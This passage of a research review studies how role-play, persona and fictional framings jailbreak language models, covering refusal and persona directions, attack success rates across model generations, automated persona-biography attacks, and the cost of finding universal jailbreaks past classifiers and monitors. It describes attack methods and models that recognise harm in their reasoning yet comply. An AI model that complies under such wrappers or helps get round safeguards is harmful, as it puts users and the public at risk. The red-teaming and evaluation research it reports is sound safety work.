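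In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction before the model writes its first token, and that different classes of attack do so in distinguishable ways. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, the contrast between harmful and benign requests stayed strong at the request, so their wrappers seem to have acted mainly on refusal. Chua and colleagues trained models to tie the two directions together, so that recognizing harm would be more likely to lead to a refusal. They report that this improved robustness without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

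Models sometimes recognize a harm and still help with it even without role-play, so role-play can't be the only cause. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open models on whether they could identify a harm and whether they gave guidance on causing it. How often they did both depended on the type of harm, from 4% of the time in the human trafficking scenarios to 79% in the surveillance scenarios.

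### Noting the risk and complying anyway

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found that role-playing models can comply with a harmful request even when this reasoning acknowledges the safety risk. Qin and colleagues identify the problem as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people justify acting against their own standards.

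The diagnosis is a useful description of the text, but a written justification may not be what caused the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and measured the same internal scores just before the reasoning began. The contrast had already weakened by then, before the model had written any justification. The model went on to give harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of wrapped HarmBench requests, compared with 0.4% and 29.5% without a wrapper.

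*HarmThoughts* (2026) classifies the steps in such reasoning that lead to harmful answers. In persona adoption, the model takes on a role or perspective that distances it from its safety training. In intent rationalization, the model justifies answering by assuming a charitable explanation of who is asking and why. A professional wrapper can encourage either step, since it supplies both a role and a respectable purpose. Under this classification, a role-play jailbreak could therefore work without the model ever taking on a harmful character.

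### Persona and refusal as directions

Researchers can look for a persona direction in a model, as they do for refusal, and compare the two. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, calculated a persona direction from the difference between prompts that told a model to be compliant and prompts that told it to be the opposite. When they added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activity at layer 20 of 32, refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. But 56.2% of the replies were degenerate or incoherent, and the other 42.2% got past the refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

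After Zhong and Li added the persona direction at layer 20, removing it at the same layer restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the removal simply undid the addition. Removing the direction two layers later is a better test, and it restored refusals to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at that later layer had no effect.

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether a model expresses a refusal, while the refusal itself forms earlier. But an addition at layer 20 can only affect processing from that layer on, so their experiment can't show where a persona described in a prompt would act.

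Cosine, the standard measure of how closely two directions agree, is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Zhong and Li found a cosine of −0.18 between the compliant persona and refusal in Llama, and −0.28 in Qwen2.5, so the compliant persona is not simply the opposite of refusal. It was also nearly unrelated to the Assistant axis, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13.

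*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* defines the persona direction differently, as the change in a model's activity when a harmful request is wrapped in role-play. It also compares transformers, the usual kind of language model, with models that rely on a memory they update as they read. Transformers instead use attention to look back at earlier tokens. In three memory-based models, the persona and refusal directions partly opposed each other, with cosines of −0.30, −0.30 and −0.49. In two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they pointed largely the same way, with cosines of 0.65 and 0.74.

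The difference depends as much on where the researchers measured as on the architecture. They took the transformer figures from the residual stream, the running total of every layer's output. In the attention component's output, before it is added to that total, the cosines were between −0.11 and 0.17. A refusal direction calculated from the residual stream also controlled refusals poorly in these tests, so the high cosines there may be little help in explaining how the wrapper works. Zhong and Li found a slightly negative cosine in the residual stream of the same Llama model, so the two groups were evidently measuring different things that they both called persona.

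How well the defense worked depended on where in the model the refusal and persona directions were measured. One persona attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on Mistral. At the attention output, strengthening refusal reduced the success rate to 77.0%, and suppressing the persona reduced it to 96.0%, but doing both reduced it to 5.0%. In the residual stream, the attack succeeded 100% of the time despite both edits, because the two directions overlapped there and suppressing the persona also cancelled the added refusal.

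Strengthening refusal is not enough to prevent harmful answers. In the same work, the edit made Falcon-Mamba, one of the models without attention, open 169 of 200 replies to role-play prompts with a disclaimer, up from 13. Many of these replies then returned to the task and gave the harmful answer. The researchers think the persona description, still in the prompt, pulls the model back into character as it writes.

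### Fictional framing

A request can be part of a story without giving the model a character to play. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) distinguishes a prompt's goal, the task the user wants done, from its framing, the way the prompt presents that task. To isolate the effect of fiction, a study would have to keep the goal fixed and change only whether the surrounding text is a story.

Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment doesn't do this. Their scenes were professional, and their closing instructions still referred to a simulation when the scene was missing. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* comes closer, since it measures fictional framing and persona role-play as separate attacks on Falcon-Mamba, with 200 harmful prompts each:

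| Attack | Success with no defense | Success with refusal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

In another of the paper's tests, the same model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of plain requests, so the fictional framing had a large effect even without a persona. It was also easier to defend against than the persona prompts. This fits the explanation that a persona keeps returning the model to its character, since a story alone gives it no character to return to. But the evidence comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, and the two kinds of prompt may differ in other ways.

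SmoothLLM, a defense that makes small random changes to the prompt, lowered the fictional attack's success rate only from 87.0% to 86.5%. It worked better against an attack that dictates the opening of the reply, whose success rate fell from 98.0% to 62.0%. A story doesn't depend on exact wording, so changing a few letters or symbols doesn't alter its meaning.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether it matters who appears to have written the harmful text in a prompt. Each prompt contained the same eight harmful answers in the same order, followed by one of 64 questions that test for broader bad behavior. The answers were presented either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as documents by someone else. The effect was 30 to 32 percentage points larger when they were presented as the assistant's own replies. Wolf and colleagues' results on Llama 2 had depended on formatting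 in a similar way.

By that reasoning, speaking as a harmful character should affect a model more than writing a story about one. The undefended rates on Falcon-Mamba don't show this, since the fictional attack succeeded slightly more often than the persona attack. But those rates count harmful answers to a single request, while the 64 questions measured whether bad behavior spread to other subjects. A fictional frame could get one harmful answer just as often and still leave the model's character largely unchanged.

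## The same prompts on older and newer models

A jailbreak prompt can stop working on newer models even if those models can still play the character it used to bring out. This happened with GPT-3.5 in November 2023, when several famous prompts failed but reworded versions got answers. To compare model generations fairly, we have to separate fixed attacks, which use the same text on every model, from adapted attacks, which are written or revised for a particular model. Fixed attacks have become much less effective. New prompts still work on 2026 models, and in one comparison of three Claude models they worked best on the newest.

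### Eleven attacks on twelve models

Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series, and judged the replies by their strict standard. They wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as violence, hate and illicit acts. They applied every method to every question, which gave 660 prompts.

Two of the eleven methods rely on role-play or a fictional scene. One uses the "do anything now" (DAN) prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, and the other, DeepInception, places the request in a story within a story. The remaining nine include turning the request into a coding task, putting it in the past tense, and building up to it over several messages.

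Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gives a complete answer to the harmful question. By that standard, success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within a single series. They describe this trend for all the methods together and don't discuss role-play separately. Some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported. Rewriting a request or splitting it into pieces can change its meaning, so the model may answer a question that is no longer the harmful one, and a looser judge would count that as a success.

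The decline shows that old prompts work less well on new models. It is weaker evidence of how those models would handle a new prompt, because the team did not tune the attacks on them. When a method needed a model to write or tune its prompts, the team used an older one, Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, to save money and keep the comparison fair. Even PAIR, which normally revises its prompts, became a fixed attack because the revising ended before the prompts were tried on newer models.

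The judge may also have been less accurate on newer models, if they mix refusals and help differently from older ones. Huang and colleagues had trained this small model on replies from Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini. It agreed with human labels 95% of the time, but that test used only replies from GPT-4o mini.

### Why a small model can look safe

Smaller models in this study sometimes had lower success rates than larger ones. Huang and colleagues explain that small models often fail to follow complex, multi-step instructions, so they produce incoherent or irrelevant replies. A model that loses track of a nested story gives no usable answer, and a strict judge scores this the same as a refusal.

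A model's success rate under a strict judge is the share of prompts it tries to answer multiplied by the share of those attempts that are complete. Suppose a small model tries to answer 80% of the prompts and completes 25% of its attempts, while a large model tries 40% and completes 90%. The small model's success rate is 20% and the large model's is 36%. The small model looks safer, even though it refuses 20% of the prompts and the large model refuses 60%.

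Tests of more capable models fit this explanation. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much accuracy Claude models lose on five benchmarks when a jailbreak surrounds the question. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.5 fell from 83.3% to 68.5% on one benchmark, while Opus 4.6 with extended thinking fell only from 92.4% to 87.3%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 also beat an older model, Sonnet 4.5, without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6 still dropped from 97.0% to 73.2% on another benchmark, but overall the loss of ability that Souly and colleagues found in jailbroken models seems to shrink as models improve.

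More capable models should therefore be more dangerous once a prompt gets past their safety training. If newer models still gave fewer complete answers in Huang and colleagues' test, their defenses against those prompts must have improved enough to outweigh their greater ability. Larger models aren't always riskier, though. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 70B refused far more requests than the 8-billion-parameter version inside the same wrapper.

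Other choices in scoring can change how a role-play method ranks against other attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them in three ways. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching, but 2.7% when scored by a model following the StrongREJECT instructions. When they changed the number and arrangement of tries, DeepInception and an attack that rewrites the request swapped places in the ranking.

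### A new biography for each model

A second line of work seems to show no decline. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues described an attack that uses invented biographies. They later extended it to models released up to 2025. The attacker thinks of a character who would know the answer to a harmful question and has the target model write a detailed life story for the character. In a new conversation, the attacker gives the model this biography, gets it to speak as the character and then asks the question.

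Collu and colleagues had the target model write the biography because models may interpret a personality trait differently. They phrased the harmful request to suit the scene, since the models tended to stop playing the character when a request was explicit. Personas based on notorious real people, such as Hitler and Pablo Escobar, didn't work, apparently because the models detected the prompt's purpose.

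They took 40 questions from Shen and colleagues' collection, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud, and created one character for each subject. To see how much of the biography was necessary, they also tried giving the model only a name. These are the numbers of questions, out of 40, that drew dangerous information, including answers that came with a warning:

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
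|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1 | 0 |
| An ordinary name, James Smith | 5 | 14 |
| The most effective name invented for a villain | 27 | 31 |
| A full biography | 38 | 40 |

A name and an instruction to play that person were enough to get an answer to most of the questions. The choice of name mattered, since GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 27 questions under one villain's name but only four under another that began with "Dr.", a title that Collu and colleagues suspect made the character seem trustworthy. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the biography helped mainly with hate speech, where names alone had failed.

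For later models, the researchers automated the attack. A second copy of the target model wrote the prompts, using examples from the manual version, and they ran each question 20 times. They got dangerous information for 39 of the 40 questions from GPT-4o mini and for all 40 from GPT-4.1 mini. The attack failed on one question with GPT-4o mini because the copy writing the prompts refused every time, so the target never received a proper request.

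The numbers 38, 39 and 40 aren't comparable, so they don't establish a slight rise in vulnerability. People attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo by hand, while the later models faced 20 automated tries per question. With that many tries, even a fairly low success rate per try could produce totals like these.

The difference between the two later models is more informative. The copy of GPT-4o mini refused to write the final request in 113 of 800 conversations, while the copy of GPT-4.1 mini refused in only one. Collu and colleagues excluded these conversations as failures of their automation. But each copy was the same model as its target, so the refusals are also evidence of the target's caution. By this measure, the newer model was much less cautious.

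The attack was also repeated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, with two questions and 20 tries per question on each model. Gemini gave dangerous information in its first reply in 37 of 40 tries. DeepSeek did so in 35, and in the other five the answer appeared on the screen before a refusal replaced it, probably because of a separate filter. These per-try success rates are high, but they come from only two questions.

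### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies measured different things:

| | Huang and colleagues | Collu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Prepared with older models and reused | Written for each target model |
| Questions | 60 in six categories | 40 in four categories |
| Tries | Replies with the randomness turned off | 20 per question on the later GPT models |
| Success | A complete answer to the original question | Dangerous information, with or without a warning |

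All of these differences except the choice of questions would tend to raise Collu and colleagues' scores. For example, a partial answer with a warning could count as a success under their scoring but fail the stricter test. Their high scores are therefore compatible with a real decline in how well old prompts work. Running fixed and adapted attacks on the same models, with the same questions and judge, would separate the two effects directly, but neither study did this.

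Collu and colleagues tried to reproduce an older attack much like persona modulation, but the target model kept flagging the prompts as violations of its usage policy. Those prompts were newly written, so new wording isn't always enough to make an older technique work. A developer may be able to train a model to recognize a general pattern, such as a thinly described character followed by an explicit harmful request.

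A prompt written by one model can also work on another. When Gemini refused to create a hacker character, the team gave it the biography that ChatGPT had written, and the attack worked. A detailed biography resembles ordinary fiction, which a developer can hardly teach a model to refuse.

### Three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared fixed and freshly written attacks on three much newer models from Anthropic, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The models were Opus 4.8, which is the oldest, Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Fable 5.1, released that September.

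The fixed attacks were six standard ways to disguise a request, such as a cipher, an encyclopedia article and a DAN-style role-play prompt. PAP, the persuasion method that Zhang and colleagues combined with their personas, used a second model to rewrite each request once, without feedback from the target. The rewrites relied on techniques such as role-play, hypothetical cases and appeals to authority. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) used feedback from the target to develop the most promising versions of a prompt and discard the rest. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judges, all leading models from different companies, rated the reply harmful.

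| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP and TAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The fixed disguises rarely worked. Franco pooled the results for all six, so we can only work out an upper limit for DAN-style role-play. Each disguise was tried 7,826 times on each model, and the six together succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Even if all of those successes came from the role-play prompt, its success rate would be only 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The best DAN-style prompts succeeded nearly every time on GPT-3.5 in early 2023, though those tests used milder questions and a different judge.

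The attacks that wrote new text succeeded much more often, and their combined success rate was highest on Fable 5.1, the newest model. PAP accounts for most of the difference from Fable 5, and role-play is only one of its techniques, so the 7.63% isn't a rate for role-play either. But Franco notes that Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when a request came with a plausible professional purpose, such as research on coercion or a novelist's need for a violent scene. The professional wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues took apart work in a similar way. For requests about psychological manipulation, the combined success rate on Fable 5.1 reached 45.6%.

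PAP doesn't adapt its prompts to the target, yet on Fable 5.1 it came within about a percentage point of TAP. An attack may therefore work without being tailored to a model, as long as it uses text that the model hasn't learned to refuse.

In about a fifth of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1 that Franco sampled and read, the reply began in the Assistant's manner, with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and then supplied what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues' personas had the opposite effect, ending the refusals without producing much help.

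### How firm the ranking is

Fable 5.1 may have faced a stronger attacker, because Franco wrote its attacks with a newer Qwen model than the one used for the two earlier models. Franco points out that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly, but TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because PAP gets only one chance at each request and so may depend more than TAP on how well the attacker writes. Franco considers the direction of the difference reliable but its size uncertain. Attacking Fable 5 with the newer Qwen model would show how much of the difference came from the attacker.

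The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so it improves a model's score. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from its empty replies. Fable 5 kept its advantage against PAP, which succeeded on 0.7% of the attempts it replied to, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

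The missing replies may not be due to the model itself. Anthropic runs Fable 5 with classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous subjects, and these could have blocked some replies. If so, part of the comparison reflects the filters around the models rather than the characters the models can play.

Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models however many of the five judges had to agree. The prompts succeeded most often on Opus 4.8 when one or two votes were required, and on Fable 5.1 when three or more were. When all five judges had to agree, the success rates were 1.4% for Opus 4.8, 0.8% for Fable 5 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1.

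A much smaller test included models from other developers. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) trained a model to write jailbreaks and gave it up to ten rounds to get Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to perform each of five harmful tasks. The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, two with Opus 4.6 and one with each of the others. Three successes came on the first message, and the fourth came when the attacker recast a request for a fraudulent email as a security-awareness simulation. The 95% confidence interval for the overall success rate runs from about 8% to 55%, so the test is too small to rank the models. It shows that a professional or academic scene could still work on leading models from three companies.

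### Role-play in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reviewers found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The card adds that Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a similar weakness to fictional and role-play framings. Reviewers based these judgments on reading test conversations, and the card gives no success rate for them.

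The card does give percentages for plain harmful requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%. The difference is in the same direction as in Franco's comparison, although much of Fable 5.1's weakness was on requests about illegal drugs and was unrelated to role-play. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website, the two models were practically equal, at 99.53% and 99.54%. Anthropic says this prompt also partly reduces the weakness for extremist personas.

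According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model cooperated with misuse less than any other the company tested. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Developers commonly assign roles in the system prompt, so a model's overall misuse score could improve while role-play prompts became more effective.

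### Thirty old jailbreaks and a new one

Two tests of Fable 5 before its release come close to a direct comparison of old and new prompts. In one, an outside company sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, both on their own and inside 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model complied with none of these requests. In the other, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute within hours developed a new jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws.

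Both teams tested the final launch version of the safeguards, so a change in the system can't explain the difference in their results. But they used different questions, and the institute had experts looking for ways past the safeguards. The card doesn't describe the new jailbreak as role-play. The tests covered the model together with its classifiers, so the 0% doesn't show that Fable 5 itself would have refused all 30 jailbreaks. Still, someone who saw only the 0% would have badly underestimated what a new prompt could do.

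New prompts don't always succeed. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 200 questions about cyberattacks, and Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information for two, both of which also had legitimate uses. In Franco's study, PAP succeeded on 1.2% of cybersecurity requests to the same model, compared with 15.7% of requests about crime and economic offenses.

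## The price of finding an attack in 2026

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak, which success rates don't measure, by running 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques against leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of $58 per reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Role-play is only one of the techniques they combined, so these prices are for jailbreaks in general.

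### What counted as a find

The team assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

That is much harder to achieve than a single harmful reply, which persona modulation could get from GPT-4 in 2023 for at most 16 cents. It is also closer to what a serious attacker needs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and the cost rises steeply if each one requires its own jailbreak.

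The threshold was stricter in practice than it appears. Checked against human labels on 600 replies, the automated judges counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those rates held throughout, a jailbreak that really worked 75% of the time would have scored about 58%, and only one that worked about 98% of the time would have reached the threshold. The counts are therefore probably too low for the weaker models. Missed successes are less likely to explain the counts of zero, because human reviewers found no real successes in 200 replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two other models that were rarely jailbroken.

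### Random and expert-guided search

For the random search, software drew 1,000 combinations of techniques from more than 100 million possible ones. For the expert-guided search, one experienced tester picked 500 combinations of the same techniques, based on what tends to work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of one by random search |
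|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but the expert also had half as many tries. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the choices to either model. Both searches did best against the same models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently without finding new ones.

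Neither search found a universal jailbreak for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Newer models weren't always harder to break. In four of the five domains, the expert's choices included at least about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. The exception was biological requests, where the number fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5.

### Turning a search into a price

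The averages of $58 and $278 are the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply total costs of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the report's appendix also estimates the cost of finding the first one and confirming that it works.

In that estimate, the attacker draws combinations at random and tries each on eight requests. If fewer than four succeed, the attacker drops it. Otherwise the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is roughly

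price per test × tests per combination × combinations tried before one works

with a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. Suppose a test costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations survive the first eight requests and 2% are universal. Each combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tests on average, and the attacker goes through about 50 combinations, for a total of $44. An attacker who gave every combination the full 103 tests would pay about $258.

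The real estimates show a similar saving. For chemical requests to Grok 4.5, the estimated cost was $102 with the short test and $719 without it. Other settings also changed the dollar amounts, but they never changed how the models ranked.

The two ways of calculating cost can give different results for where a model is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices an attack on Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, well below the overall $58. But in the appendix, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed, at $206. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, since a jailbreak counted even if it worked in only one domain, and neither search found one for biological requests to Grok 4.5.

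### What "more than $14,000" means

When a search finds nothing, the appendix gives a lower limit of $14,200 on the price of finding an attack, based on a standard calculation. If a share *p* of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 work. At that rate, an attacker would have to try an average of about 334 to find one that works.

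This is a limit on the average, and some attackers would succeed sooner. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker has about a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries. Many jailbreaks could also exist within this limit, because 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000.

The figure can't be used to rank the models that reached it. It is $14,200 for every model and domain where no attack was found, even though the cost formula depends on each model's price per test. It also stays the same when the attacker skips the short test. For example, it doesn't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or by how much.

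It also covers only the techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit and assumes the attacker already has that toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that revise a prompt in response to the target's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that such attacks still drew some harmful answers from both models, though it counted individual requests, not universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, two other models on which FAR.AI found none.

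### Hours of expert time

These are the institute's published figures for the working time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak:

| System | Subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | more than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
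| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | often within hours |

The top two rows, from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), show a roughly fortyfold increase in the time needed to find an attack. Some of the increase is because the tester found and used a publicly known weakness in the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one. The ten minutes for the earlier system don't include the time someone else spent discovering that weakness. The institute doesn't name the systems, so they may not be successive models from one company.

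The Decoder reported that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final safeguards worked. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, and it expects more testing to find similar ones.

These figures don't show that jailbreaks kept taking longer to find after 2025, but cyber requests may have been easier to get answered than biological ones to begin with. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) gave five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Six hours for a cyber jailbreak could therefore be a large increase for that subject, though slightly less than the earlier figure for biology.

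FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the charges for running tests but not the labor of building the toolkit or choosing the expert's combinations, while the institute's hours cover skilled labor but not computing. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, a tenth of the lower limit for random search. Attacking a well-defended model may therefore cost less with an expert than with many random tries.

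However, an outsider would probably need longer to find an attack than the institute's testers. For GPT-5.6, the testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, see the exact wording of its policies and watch in real time how its classifiers labeled each message. In earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some protections and account enforcement so that the institute could examine individual parts of the system.

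OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It fixed what it found before launch, but the institute's testers still found others within hours.

### Protection outside the model

Most of the protection added between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 seems to have come from outside the model. In OpenAI's tests without the surrounding safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, and the share of safe replies to the most severe biological requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI had added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an answer partway through. It reports that GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

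One of OpenAI's tests comes close to isolating those outer layers. The company ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a cybersecurity benchmark, using the best universal jailbreak from its automated search. The model completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking turned off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. But it scored 83.6% without the jailbreak, so it apparently wasn't refusing these tasks anyway. The test therefore shows how well the outer layers stopped one attack, but little about the model's own resistance.

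FAR.AI's data point the same way for some subjects. The team sent its requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked them before the model began to write. The table sets those rates, averaged over the two halves of the request set, beside the appendix's cost estimates:

| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
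|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% |

Biology is the only domain in which random search found no attacks on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their systems also blocked the most plain requests there. This is good evidence that filters were a large part of the reason, though the companies may also have trained the models harder on biology. Blocking plain requests isn't always enough to prevent attacks. Grok 4.5's system blocked 39% of those about chemistry, yet attacks on it were still cheapest to find in that domain.

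GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted attacks in chemistry, although its system blocked almost nothing in advance. The model may have refused, or a monitor may have stopped the answer after it began, but the blocking rates don't include either case. For Claude Fable 5, the system blocked every plain request in all five domains, so its score of zero is very little evidence of which characters the model could play without the filters.

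The UK AI Security Institute likewise attributes progress to safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so more capable models aren't safer by default.

The cost of account monitoring to an attacker is harder to estimate. OpenAI can restrict or ban users who repeatedly ask for dangerous help. An attacker who tried 334 combinations on eight requests each would send about 2,700 harmful messages, which should attract attention. FAR.AI's dollar estimates don't include lost accounts, so they may understate a real attacker's costs, although someone with several accounts could spread the messages across them.

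OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, moved some of the protection back into the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the gap is uncertain because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the fixed prompts in its jailbreak tests came from attacker models told to break earlier GPT models, which puts the earlier models at a disadvantage. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra also did better against different attackers that adapted over several messages. The model itself had evidently improved, at least against attacks generated by OpenAI's own methods.

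### Role-play in the combinations

FAR.AI's results can't show whether role-play alone is still enough. FAR.AI includes role-play and fictional framings in its toolkit, but treats a persona as an addition to another technique that carries the request. In the published report, it also hides the techniques' names when comparing their effects, so readers can't tell how much a persona added.

None of these tests shows a role-play prompt alone getting help with weapons or cyberattacks from the best-defended systems. But the institute doesn't publish its jailbreaks, and some may rely on role-play. On milder subjects, users can still get harmful answers by giving a plausible professional purpose, as Franco found with Fable 5.1.

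## Attempts to keep the model in its Assistant character

Much of the difficulty of attacking leading systems in 2026 came from filters and monitors outside the model. Researchers have also tried to change the model itself, so that a prompt can't easily draw it away from the Assistant character. Such a method might reduce the number of characters the model can play, make the harmful ones less probable, or weaken the link between a prompt and the character it brings out. Any of these could make harmful characters harder to elicit, but only the first would remove any. Each could also make the model worse at playing characters that users have good reasons to ask for.

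### A direction for likeness to the Assistant

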